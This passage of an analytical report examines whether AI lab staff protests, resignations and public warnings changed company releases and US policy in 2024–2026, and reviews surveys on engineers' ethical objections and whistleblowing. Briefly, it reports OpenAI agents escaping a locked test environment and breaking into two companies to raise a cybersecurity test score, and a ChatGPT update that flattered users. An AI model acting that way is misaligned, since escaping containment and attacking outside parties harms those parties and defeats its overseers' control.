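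The staff may have achieved more on OpenAI's own policies. In the spring some were unhappy that the company supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability. Within weeks OpenAI dropped that bill and endorsed a much stronger one, which Build American AI then endorsed too. By September Lehane (2026) was calling for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Employees told Curi that they had helped bring this about, and a source close to the administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company. An OpenAI spokesperson instead credited the pace of the technology. People close to the labs also told Curi that executives were adapting to a public that had turned against AI, which would have pushed OpenAI the same way. The company's tolerance had limits, and on 1 October it dismissed three employees for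 allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

### Have staff ever changed a release?

No mass protest at a frontier AI lab is known to have stopped or delayed a release. This is partly because few employees know a launch date far in advance, most own equity that a successful launch makes more valuable, and a rival is often about to release something similar. The documented cases of employees stopping or delaying a release mostly involve a few people inside the review process.

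The best evidence comes from Murati's sworn testimony about OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal group that reviews new models before release. She said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip this review. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman*). Murati had checked with Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's. She made sure the model went through the review anyway, but nothing in her testimony shows that the review changed the model or its launch date.

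In 2022 Microsoft had already begun testing GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the same safety board approved it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists this deployment among the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman as chief executive. The staff, most of whom had not heard the directors' reasons, got him reinstated.

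The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Murati had also repeatedly delayed the launches of OpenAI's search and voice features because she thought they weren't ready. This counts as "delay or narrower use", and she could do it because she ran the teams that built the features.

OpenAI's researchers and leaders agreed on an earlier delay. In February 2019 the researchers announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the full version for fear of misuse, releasing larger versions in stages until November. In August two graduate students published their own copy of the full model, so people could get something similar before OpenAI finished its staged release.

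Reviewers with less authority have had less success. In March 2023, two Google employees who assessed AI products recommended against launching the chatbot Bard, according to the New York Times. Their manager reportedly removed the recommendation from their report. The manager replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and that the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether to launch. Google released Bard that month and said these internal debates were why it did so as a limited experiment. If so, the reviewers changed the wording or procedure of the launch, and perhaps made the release slightly narrower.

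OpenAI safety staff told the Washington Post that they had to squeeze their tests of GPT-4o into about a week in May 2024 to meet a launch date managers had already chosen. OpenAI launched the model on schedule and said it had not cut corners.

In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the behaviour of a planned ChatGPT update felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because its measurements and feedback from users who tried it were favourable. The update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and OpenAI withdrew it within days after public complaints. The company later admitted that launching it had been the wrong decision, and said that concerns about a model's behaviour could block future launches even when the measurements were good.

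## Do resignations and public warnings work?

A single resignation seldom hurts an AI lab much, so a researcher who quits in protest depends on others, such as colleagues, recruits, customers or legislators, to act. Since 2024 several researchers have left OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings about safety, and most of those warnings changed little. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew a much wider response. Dozens of members of Congress called for action, but Congress had passed no law in response by early December.

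### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

Leike and Sutskever, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team on controlling superhuman AI, left the company in May 2024. In 2023 OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, and that OpenAI needed to put safety first. Altman replied publicly that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do.

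OpenAI then took these steps:

- Within days it disbanded the Superalignment team and moved the work into other research groups.
- On 28 May it set up a safety committee of directors, including Altman, and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. The same announcement said that OpenAI had begun training its next frontier model.
- In September Altman left the committee, and OpenAI said the remaining members could delay a release over safety concerns.
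- In October Miles Brundage, who had advised on how ready the company was for much more capable AI, resigned, and OpenAI broke up his team too.

This rates "changed wording or procedure". The committee can delay a release, which is a real decision right, but directors hold it, not the researchers who had complained. The departures were also only one reason to create the committee, because OpenAI was dealing with the scandal over its exit agreements in the same two weeks. Nothing suggests the company trained or released a model later than planned because Leike left.

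A similar departure from Anthropic had even less visible effect. The Turkish news site Harici reports that Mrinank Sharma left the company's safety team early in 2026, writing that the world was in danger. No change at Anthropic is known to have followed.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. The agents had then broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

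A week later, employees of several frontier labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

Mowshowitz reproduces the open letter in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signers wrote that leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They said society might need more time, but competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. So they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the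 tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signers asked for the ability to slow down if needed, according to The Decoder, but did not yet ask anyone to do so. The Decoder also notes that they disagreed with one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said companies had to coordinate to slow down. Another OpenAI signer was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight a permanent pause.

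Support was uneven. Mowshowitz quotes a count from the evening of 28 July, which used LinkedIn for the number of employees:

| Company | Signers | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These are small shares, but the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Leike also signed, as an employee of Anthropic, which he had joined soon after leaving OpenAI.

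In this letter, unlike the petitions about Maven or Nimbus, staff did not ask their employers to give anything up. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, but doing so would have had very little downside for them (*K* was close to zero in the bargaining rule), so their endorsement is poor evidence that staff had changed management's mind. Amodei's signature suggests that staff and management already agreed, at least at Anthropic.

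Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction from AI, thought the letter understated the danger. It opens by saying that a better future "is not guaranteed". Soares compared this to engineers who disagree over whether a bridge is likely to collapse and then announce that better commutes are not guaranteed. Mowshowitz agreed that the opening was weak but defended the trade-off, since blunter wording would have attracted fewer and less senior signers. Six weeks later Coxon, who did not need anyone else to sign, was much blunter.

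### Coxon resigns and Hubinger agrees

By early September several people with authority were already calling for a slower pace. On the 4th, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to work together on pacing, in a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026). On the 6th, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted Pachocki as saying that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

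Coxon posted his resignation on X on 8 September. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" within the decade, and that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested. The post had more than 115 million views by 9 September and more than 150 million by 10 September.

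Coxon asked for little that anyone could enact. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of the race, though he didn't call it fake. He believed that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Forlini (2026) complained that he had not answered the essential question of what people were supposed to do.

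On 9 September Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic and still worked there, replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and put the chance of that happening within the next decade at more than 10%. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), he also said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling systems smarter than the people building them. Other current employees publicly agreed with him.

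The News International argues that Hubinger's confirmation is why Congress listened to Coxon after ignoring earlier warnings. It probably helped, because listeners could suspect Coxon, who had resigned, of holding a grudge, wanting attention or having misunderstood colleagues he had known for only four months. Hubinger had worked on the problem for longer and had current knowledge and something to lose.

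A second witness can make a warning much more convincing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a senator thinks there is a 20% chance that many people at the labs really fear extinction, which is odds of 1 to 4. If a resignation like Coxon's is twice as likely when this is true as when it is false, the odds rise to 1 to 2, or 33%. If a senior colleague's public agreement is eight times as likely when it is true, the odds then rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. This assumes that the two men would not be wrong for the same reason.

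But the senator has learned only what people at the labs believe. Hubinger was an excellent source on that, but a much less certain one on whether AI will in fact kill everyone, because colleagues at the same company could all misjudge the risk in the same way. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from serving staff more shocking than the resignation, presumably because they showed people continuing work they thought might be lethal.

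Confirmation can't be the whole explanation either. Altman had publicly agreed with Leike in 2024, at least in general terms, and Congress did not react in anything like the same way.

### The response in Congress

Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) judged the reaction broader than after earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, and noticed that it included lawmakers who rarely spoke forcefully about AI. Most were Democrats. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, counted dozens of members calling for urgent action, with very different ideas of what it should be:

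- Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bill he had written with the Republican Nathaniel Moran to require a "kill switch" that a person could use to shut an AI system down.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
- Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI.
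- Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session of Congress.

Because Coxon had not asked for a particular law, members could agree with him and still disagree with one another about nearly everything.

The Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating the most promising bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it the following week. Four days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) described a draft that would have required companies to show that they were taking reasonable precautions. The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

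The momentum lasted about a week. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported on the 15th that President Trump still opposed regulation. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on a separate AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), and Senator John Kennedy was about to introduce a kill-switch bill. But *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators said none of the bills was moving. The House had only four working days left before the November election.

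By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that the two parties had not agreed on the bill, so a committee could take it up only in the short session after the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). He said this frustrated him.

Coxon was due to testify on 5 October before the New York City Council, which was considering its own AI bills. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after the speaker warned that the council could subpoena them. Democrats in Washington also kept making proposals, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes draft House legislation to make it easier to sue AI developers and a Senate framework on catastrophic risks.

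### What the company leaders asked for

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of other large AI companies joined the call within two days.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law made coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which did not by itself require it to slow down.

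On 30 November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlining a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on using AI to build its successors, and power to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. The speed limit might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still called a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, according to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

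Anthropic had also begun to act without a law. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists the main changes:

- The company put off pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the models better against theft and improve their alignment.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, which made some launches late.
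- It was moving more than 100 technical staff, including several senior leaders of capabilities work, to alignment, security and safeguards. Dozens had moved already.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on improving later ones.

The waiting period is an experiment and is at most a quarter as long as the one Amodei suggested for the law. The training delay is more substantial. Amodei pointed out that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said no security incident had forced the decision.

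By early December 2026 these measures had reached very different stages:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune's bill | Under negotiation, with no agreement by 29 September and no known introduction since |
| Lieu and Moran's kill-switch bill | Introduced in the House |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Sponsors asked for a vote in September, and none is known to have followed |
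| Sanders and Casar's pause and ban | Promised in September |
| Amodei's federal law | Proposed in outline |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Work had begun |
| Anthropic's training delay | In effect until at least January |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Adopted as an experiment |

Congress had enacted none of the bills. The White House came closest to answering the July letter. Amodei credits the White House with an Accord on Super Intelligence, which advocates industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators, and with setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

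### How much of this did staff cause?

Coxon can't have caused the Senate bill. Thune told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". The three senators were already negotiating before the resignation, although The News International says the resignation brought them onto the same legislation.

Coxon probably deserves credit for the sudden rise in attention. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in July, and the staff letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins, but members of Congress began making large numbers of statements only after 8 September. The summer recess is a weak explanation for the delay, since the House was also away the week Coxon resigned and its members reacted anyway.

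The break-ins still made people more willing to believe Coxon. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, observes that others had given similar warnings before. The best comparison is Sharma, who left the same company with a similar warning earlier that year, before anyone knew that AI agents would attack real companies. Coxon also resigned two months before an election, when worried members of Congress had more reason to voice their concern. The comparison can't separate the effects of the break-ins, the coming election, Hubinger's confirmation and Coxon's blunter wording, because all four were present in September.

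The election may have encouraged speeches about AI while making legislation less likely. Many Democrats told Solender that they would deal with AI in 2027 if they won a majority, which gave them less reason to compromise in September. They won both chambers in November, so the new Congress will be a better test of whether the attention lasted.

It is harder to say what influenced the company leaders. Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down: AI was speeding up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had attacked companies they had not been told to attack. He did not give Coxon's resignation as a reason. He had signed the July letter, and Altman had said that month that the industry might have to pace development. The resignation may have led Amodei to publish his essay sooner, but he was probably already coming to favor a slowdown.

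The same doubt applies to Anthropic's training delay, which the outcome scale grades as "delay or narrower use". The delay began two months after Coxon complained of a race, and he might have wanted something like it. But the company had also told investors and regulators that AI was transforming its research, and it had its own interest in protecting its models better. OpenAI's pause in July has a much clearer cause, the break-in, and no staff protest came before it.

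Staff may have influenced Anthropic more steadily through recruitment. Amodei writes that many people joined the company because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a public resignation can hurt a lab by giving the next candidate a reason to go elsewhere. Amodei has an interest in this account, since it justifies building frontier models to set an example. Mowshowitz adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice they do not really care about.

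Even a real delay at one lab doesn't slow the others. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei announced his lab's delay, Google DeepMind had attributed Gemini's recent gains to AI's help in building AI.

### Alarmist or self-serving?

One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who bring extreme predictions to Congress usually damage their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a special committee on AI, partly so that other members' staff wouldn't have to study AI themselves.

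On 5 October Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, publicly accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach", citing Amodei's own estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly", as well as Coxon and Hubinger. *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026) quotes Moreno asking how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. He said investors were discussing valuing the company at close to $2 trillion.

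Others suspected that the warnings were good for business. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic urged labs in June to slow down or temporarily pause, days after it had reportedly filed to go public. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Amodei's November essay came less than two weeks after the shares began trading. A warning that a product may soon surpass its makers can also advertise the product, and an industry-wide slowdown would benefit a company that is already ahead.

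This suspicion is reasonable for Anthropic but weak for Coxon, who told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", because he had left before his shares vested. It is not clear that even the companies profit from raising alarm. Rozen reported that AI-related shares fell around the world on 14 September after the companies' leaders called for a slower pace. Someone with a financial interest can still be right about the danger, so that interest is mainly a reason to look for evidence from people who don't share it.

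### The case against leaving

Hirschman worried that the people who care most leave first, and OpenAI's safety staff are a fair example. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that a group of about 30 people working on the safety of highly capable AI had shrunk to about 16. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of the original 30 would have objected to a rushed launch and that all 14 who left were among them. The share of objectors would have fallen from 67% to 38%, and a manager who asked the team for its view would now hear a majority in favour of launching, even if nobody had changed their mind or been frightened into silence.

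Replacements could raise the share of worried staff again, but people with the same worries may be less likely to apply if they know why their predecessors left. Those who stay have also seen that objecting didn't work.

How much is lost when someone resigns depends on who leaves. Leike had led a team and could argue with OpenAI's leaders directly, and he took his expertise to a competitor, Anthropic. Coxon trained models, had been at Anthropic for four months and left the industry, so the company's internal safety debate probably lost little. Coxon also had a far larger audience than Joseph Rotblat, who wasn't allowed to tell his colleagues why he was leaving Los Alamos in 1944.

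Hubinger's case shows that people can sometimes issue a warning without resigning. His statement carried weight because he still worked at Anthropic, and he kept whatever influence he had there. Stan was still describing him as an Anthropic researcher in October. But Hubinger may have taken less of a risk than it seemed, because Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "on far more than I disagree with him". An employee whose chief executive thought the warning was nonsense would have more reason to resign before speaking.

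## What do surveys and larger datasets show about who is heard?

Most engineers with an ethical worry about their work never speak to a reporter, so surveys are the main way to find out what happens to them. The surveys published so far show what people did about their concerns and what stopped them, but don't measure how often objections succeed.

### What engineers did about their concerns

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were supposed to work on. The survey ran for 87 days in 2022 and drew 115 responses, and 21 of the respondents also gave interviews. Seventeen of them were worried about military uses, 14 about privacy, 13 about advertising and 11 about surveillance.

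The response to a concern depended largely on how much of the business it called into question. When one engineer reported an error in crane-safety simulations, people listened eagerly because recent accidents had made everyone nervous. The same engineer objected to a feature that rounded off map coordinates, because it would wrongly deny some people flood insurance. He suggested flagging borderline properties for further checks. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. An engineer at a payday lender saw no point in complaining at all, since he would have been asking the founders to close the company.

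Some engineers had more success when they presented their ethical objections as business concerns. One researcher disliked facial identification (working out who is in a picture). He told his managers that the team was too small for it, and got his project switched to the easier task of checking whether two pictures show the same person. A count of petitions would not include this kind of success.

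Refusing to do the work had mixed results. An engineer on hospital software refused to put patients at risk with a rushed update and told his manager to write him up or fire him. Management reconsidered. People who resigned usually heard that the company had replaced them. But one thought his departure had probably doomed the project, since nobody else on it could program well. In another case, a client cancelled a project after a contractor left. In the bargaining rule *p × C > K*, one person withdrawing their labour can make *C* large on a small, shaky project, but this is rarely true at Google.

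Money and visas also affected how easily people could act. One man found it easier because he had just received a life insurance payout. Another explained that Indian engineers on American H-1B work visas who lose a job must find a new one quickly or leave the country. Respondents disagreed about what made speaking up easier. Several wanted trust and approachable managers, but others found it harder to confront a boss they liked.

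Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had concerns and were willing to describe them, so their numbers can't show how common such concerns are. The participants' accounts are also one-sided, and managers might remember the same disputes differently.

### How many would refuse?

For *A New Digital Divide?*, Miklian and Hoelscher (2025) surveyed 421 software developers in and around Silicon Valley in mid-2024. They asked what the developers would do if pressured to restrict "certain human freedoms or liberties", and gave the example of a security feature that could be used to watch citizens. 74% said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue. Over half had at some point regretted the social impact of a project at their current company.

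The 74% doesn't measure how many developers would do something terrible. Many ordinary security features could be used for surveillance, and some respondents may have had those in mind. But people like to look principled in surveys, which would push the figure down. The sample was not random, and the study doesn't separate those who would refuse from those who would only tell a manager.

Even if the 26% figure is accurate, staff have less power than it suggests. Suppose each member of an eight-person team has a 26% chance of objecting, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person objects is 91% (1 − 0.74⁸), but the chance that most of the team objects is only about 3%. Managers would hear an objection in nearly every team and almost always have enough people left to build the feature. Staff can change this only by persuading one another, so that their choices are no longer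 independent.

IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) asked people in the industry about these results. Andrew Duca, who founded a tax software company, said developers were now more afraid of not finding another job. He also thought high pay kept people quiet, and that if you earn seven figures you will "turn your head to a lot of things". High pay can also have the opposite effect, since savings let a person leave.

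### Product managers

Engineers in the study by Widder and colleagues often had to persuade a product manager, who sets a team's priorities and decides what it builds next. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) asked product managers about generative AI through 25 interviews in the United States and an online survey of 303 people in product-related jobs in several countries.

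Most of the product managers didn't think the ethical decisions were theirs to make. They saw themselves as upholding standards senior leaders had set, and some at larger companies assumed that another team had already checked the product. So an engineer may take a concern to a product manager who thinks someone higher up is responsible, while the people higher up have never heard about the concern.

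About 80% of respondents reported at least one responsible practice, but the easier ones were the most common. Some 47% had taken steps to protect data privacy, 25% had audited an AI tool and 14% had done adversarial testing, which means attacking a system to find its faults. One interviewee explained that promotions depended on shipping products.

Smith and colleagues then used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome differ between groups, and adjusted for company size and industry. The odds of adversarial testing were 14.44 times as high where the company had a policy on generative AI. Leadership commitment was associated with odds 1.9 to 4.4 times as high, depending on the practice. The paper describes practices as becoming "up to fourteen times more likely", which overstates the results because odds are not probabilities. If 5% of people at companies without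 a policy did adversarial testing, the odds would be 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 14.44 gives a probability of about 43%, nearly nine times the original 5%.

The regression doesn't show that writing a policy causes testing. A company that takes AI risks seriously may do both, and the same person reported on both. Only about half of the sample described themselves as product managers. When asked about obstacles, some 77% of respondents ticked a lack of clarity about what responsibility means and 27% ticked "none", so at least 4% gave inconsistent answers by ticking both. Google funded the research, though it isn't obvious which way that would bias it.

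The survey's eight practices did not include delaying or stopping a launch, so the study provides little evidence about the deployment decisions that staff most often fight over.

### The rise of organised protest

Workers with scattered objections could gain leverage by acting together, and collective action has become much more common. Anway's *Tech Worker Activism Presents Opportunities for Building Worker Power* cites counts by Collective Action in Tech, a group that records protests in the industry. The group found one workplace action by American tech workers in 2012 and nearly 70 in 2021. The real growth was probably smaller, because a record built from public reports misses more actions from years when few people were looking for them. The counts also include many kinds of workers besides engineers, and they don't show whether the actions succeeded.

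Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025), in *Unlikely Organizers*, used a database of protests to study why well-paid professionals had taken up labour activism. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) summarises their finding that taking part in social and ethical activism strongly predicts that tech workers will later organise as a workforce. The DeepMind staff who turned to unions after the Pentagon deal fit this pattern. Perhaps workers who lose an argument about a contract learn how little say they have, but the same outspoken people might have done both anyway. If the activism does lead to the organising, a petition graded "no change" may still have an effect years later.

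Sum and colleagues interviewed 44 American tech worker-organisers from 28 workplaces, and found that layoffs, outsourcing and unstable jobs made organising harder. Because all 44 had organised anyway, the study can't show how many people the same conditions deterred. Among the 21 people Widder and colleagues interviewed, only one mentioned trying to organise a union, and he had been doing it alone.

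### Does scarce talent still give staff power?

Belfield argued in 2020 that AI workers had succeeded because they were scarce and shared a culture, having attended the same few conferences and published in the same places. He cited a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought harmful, compared with 5% of tech workers generally.

He also saw how this might end. Estimates of the number of AI specialists ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and more students were enrolling. More potential replacements would weaken staff unless demand grew as fast, and a bigger community might be less united. To judge bargaining power he borrowed five economic factors from labour research, and each has developed differently since:

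| Factor | Belfield's view in 2020 | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| The product | Needs constant upkeep, and consumer companies fear bad publicity | ChatGPT users boycotted OpenAI over its Pentagon deal, but classified work has a single customer |
| Rules of bargaining | Favour employers, with few unions and many secrecy agreements | OpenAI dropped its harshest exit terms, and DeepMind staff are seeking union recognition |
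| Dependence on skilled staff | High, because replacements are hard to find | AI writes a growing share of the code |
| Supply and demand | Too few specialists | Layoffs have reached engineers, while star researchers earn more than ever |
| Willingness to act together | Fairly high | Lower over military work, but almost total at OpenAI in 2023 |

The growing use of AI to write code could weaken engineers in two ways. It lowers *C*, because staff can't withhold work they no longer do. It may also lower *p*, because people who fear for their jobs are less likely to carry out a threat. *What do software developers think about the automation of their work* (Krzywdzinski, 2026), an international survey, found that most developers were cautiously optimistic about their prospects, but those whose work was already highly automated worried significantly more about job security. It also found that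 the remaining tasks were less standardised and still needed problem-solving and collaboration. The people who do them may become harder to replace, even if there are fewer of them.

Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, still relies on Belfield's argument about scarcity and culture, but adds that resistance among AI workers seems to have weakened in recent years. Widder and colleagues dispute the part about culture. None of their interviewees who worked on AI considered themselves organised or spoke of belonging to a wider AI community. But only one of the 21 worked for a very large technology company at the time, and Belfield was mainly describing researchers at corporate and academic labs. Both accounts can be right if only a fairly small group has this power.

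In 2026, Belfield's argument still holds for researchers whom rival labs would readily hire, which helps to explain why OpenAI's leaders have given way so often. It no longer holds for software engineers in general. Belfield also suggested that employees had become a "veto player" on military AI, meaning that any change would need their agreement. Google's employees did not have that power in 2026, when the company's contract went ahead without their agreement.

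### Who exposes fraud

Studies of corporate fraud use much larger samples than studies of technology ethics. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. No single group dominated. Employees accounted for about 17% of detections, the media and industry regulators for 13% each, auditors for 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main stock market regulator, for 7%.

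Employees had the best access to information but often suffered for using it. In 82% of the cases where an employee's name became public, the person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or having their job significantly changed. Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to come forward. People who expose fraud against the American government can receive a share of the money it recovers. Such rewards are common in health care because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% elsewhere, though other differences between the industries may explain part of the gap.

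The study could include only frauds that somebody had exposed, so it can't show what share of employees who knew about a fraud said anything, or how often a report had no effect.

### What a busy hotline means

Internal reports normally stay secret, but Stubben and Welch obtained records of them from NAVEX Global, which runs reporting hotlines for other companies. In a 2018 summary in *Harvard Business Review*, they described more than a million reports from over 900 American public companies. An increase of one standard deviation in the use of a company's internal reporting system was followed by 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years. Their full paper, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, appeared in 2020.

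More complaints can be a good sign, because the number of reports depends on how willing people are to report problems as well as on how much goes wrong. In a hypothetical example, one company has 100 problems a year, but its staff are frightened and report only 10 of them. A better-run company has 40 problems, and its staff report 20. The second company has twice as many reports but fewer than half as many problems. Its managers also learn of those 20 problems early enough to fix them before anybody sues.

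This doesn't prove that hotlines work, because good managers may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons, such as treating customers and staff fairly. In that case, a hotline would do nothing for a badly run company. American law has required listed companies to have a confidential channel for accounting complaints since the early 2000s, so the study mostly compares firms that use their channels a lot with firms that use them little. Separating the effect of the channel from the effect of the culture around it would take something closer to an experiment, such as a company improving its hotline at some randomly chosen sites before others.

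Frontier labs don't routinely publish comparable figures. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies, wants labs to publish how often staff use internal channels and how the company handled their reports. But an outsider who doesn't know whether staff trust the channel could easily misread a low number as good news. *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, says that many current and former insiders did not know, understand or trust their companies' systems. One felt uncomfortable asking about the procedure, and another expected subtle consequences for using it, though not dismissal. A campaign has reason to choose its most worrying interviews, so these accounts are evidence that the problem exists but not of how common it is.

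AIWI has also designed an anonymous survey for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It includes trivial questions that only someone inside the companies could answer, to keep out impostors. The results would still come from volunteers, but they would allow a first comparison between labs.

### When managers act on what they hear

Management researchers use "employee voice" for any suggestion or concern that staff raise at work, most of it routine. They distinguish promotive voice, which proposes an improvement, from prohibitive voice, which warns that something is harmful or should stop. Chamberlin, Newton and LePine (2017) found in a meta-analysis that employees who offered more promotive voice tended to have better job performance, which supervisors usually rate, while those who offered more prohibitive voice tended to have worse. These correlations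 don't show whether supervisors mark people down for warnings or people in difficult jobs have more to warn about.

Burris (2012) examined managers' reactions directly, in a field study and in experiments. Managers were less likely to endorse ideas that challenged existing practices than ideas that supported them. They also rated the challengers as worse performers and tended to see them as less loyal and more threatening. The researcher who blamed a small team for his doubts about facial identification had found a way to avoid this reaction.

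Who is speaking also matters. Howell, Harrison and colleagues (2015) compared how much 693 employees at American credit unions said they spoke up with how much their supervisors noticed. For the same amount of speaking up, supervisors gave more credit to full-time staff, members of the ethnic majority and people with many connections at work. Groups with lower status could not make up the difference by speaking up more. This may be one reason the organisers of Google's 2026 letter pointed out how many directors and vice presidents had signed it.

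### From fraud to forecasts

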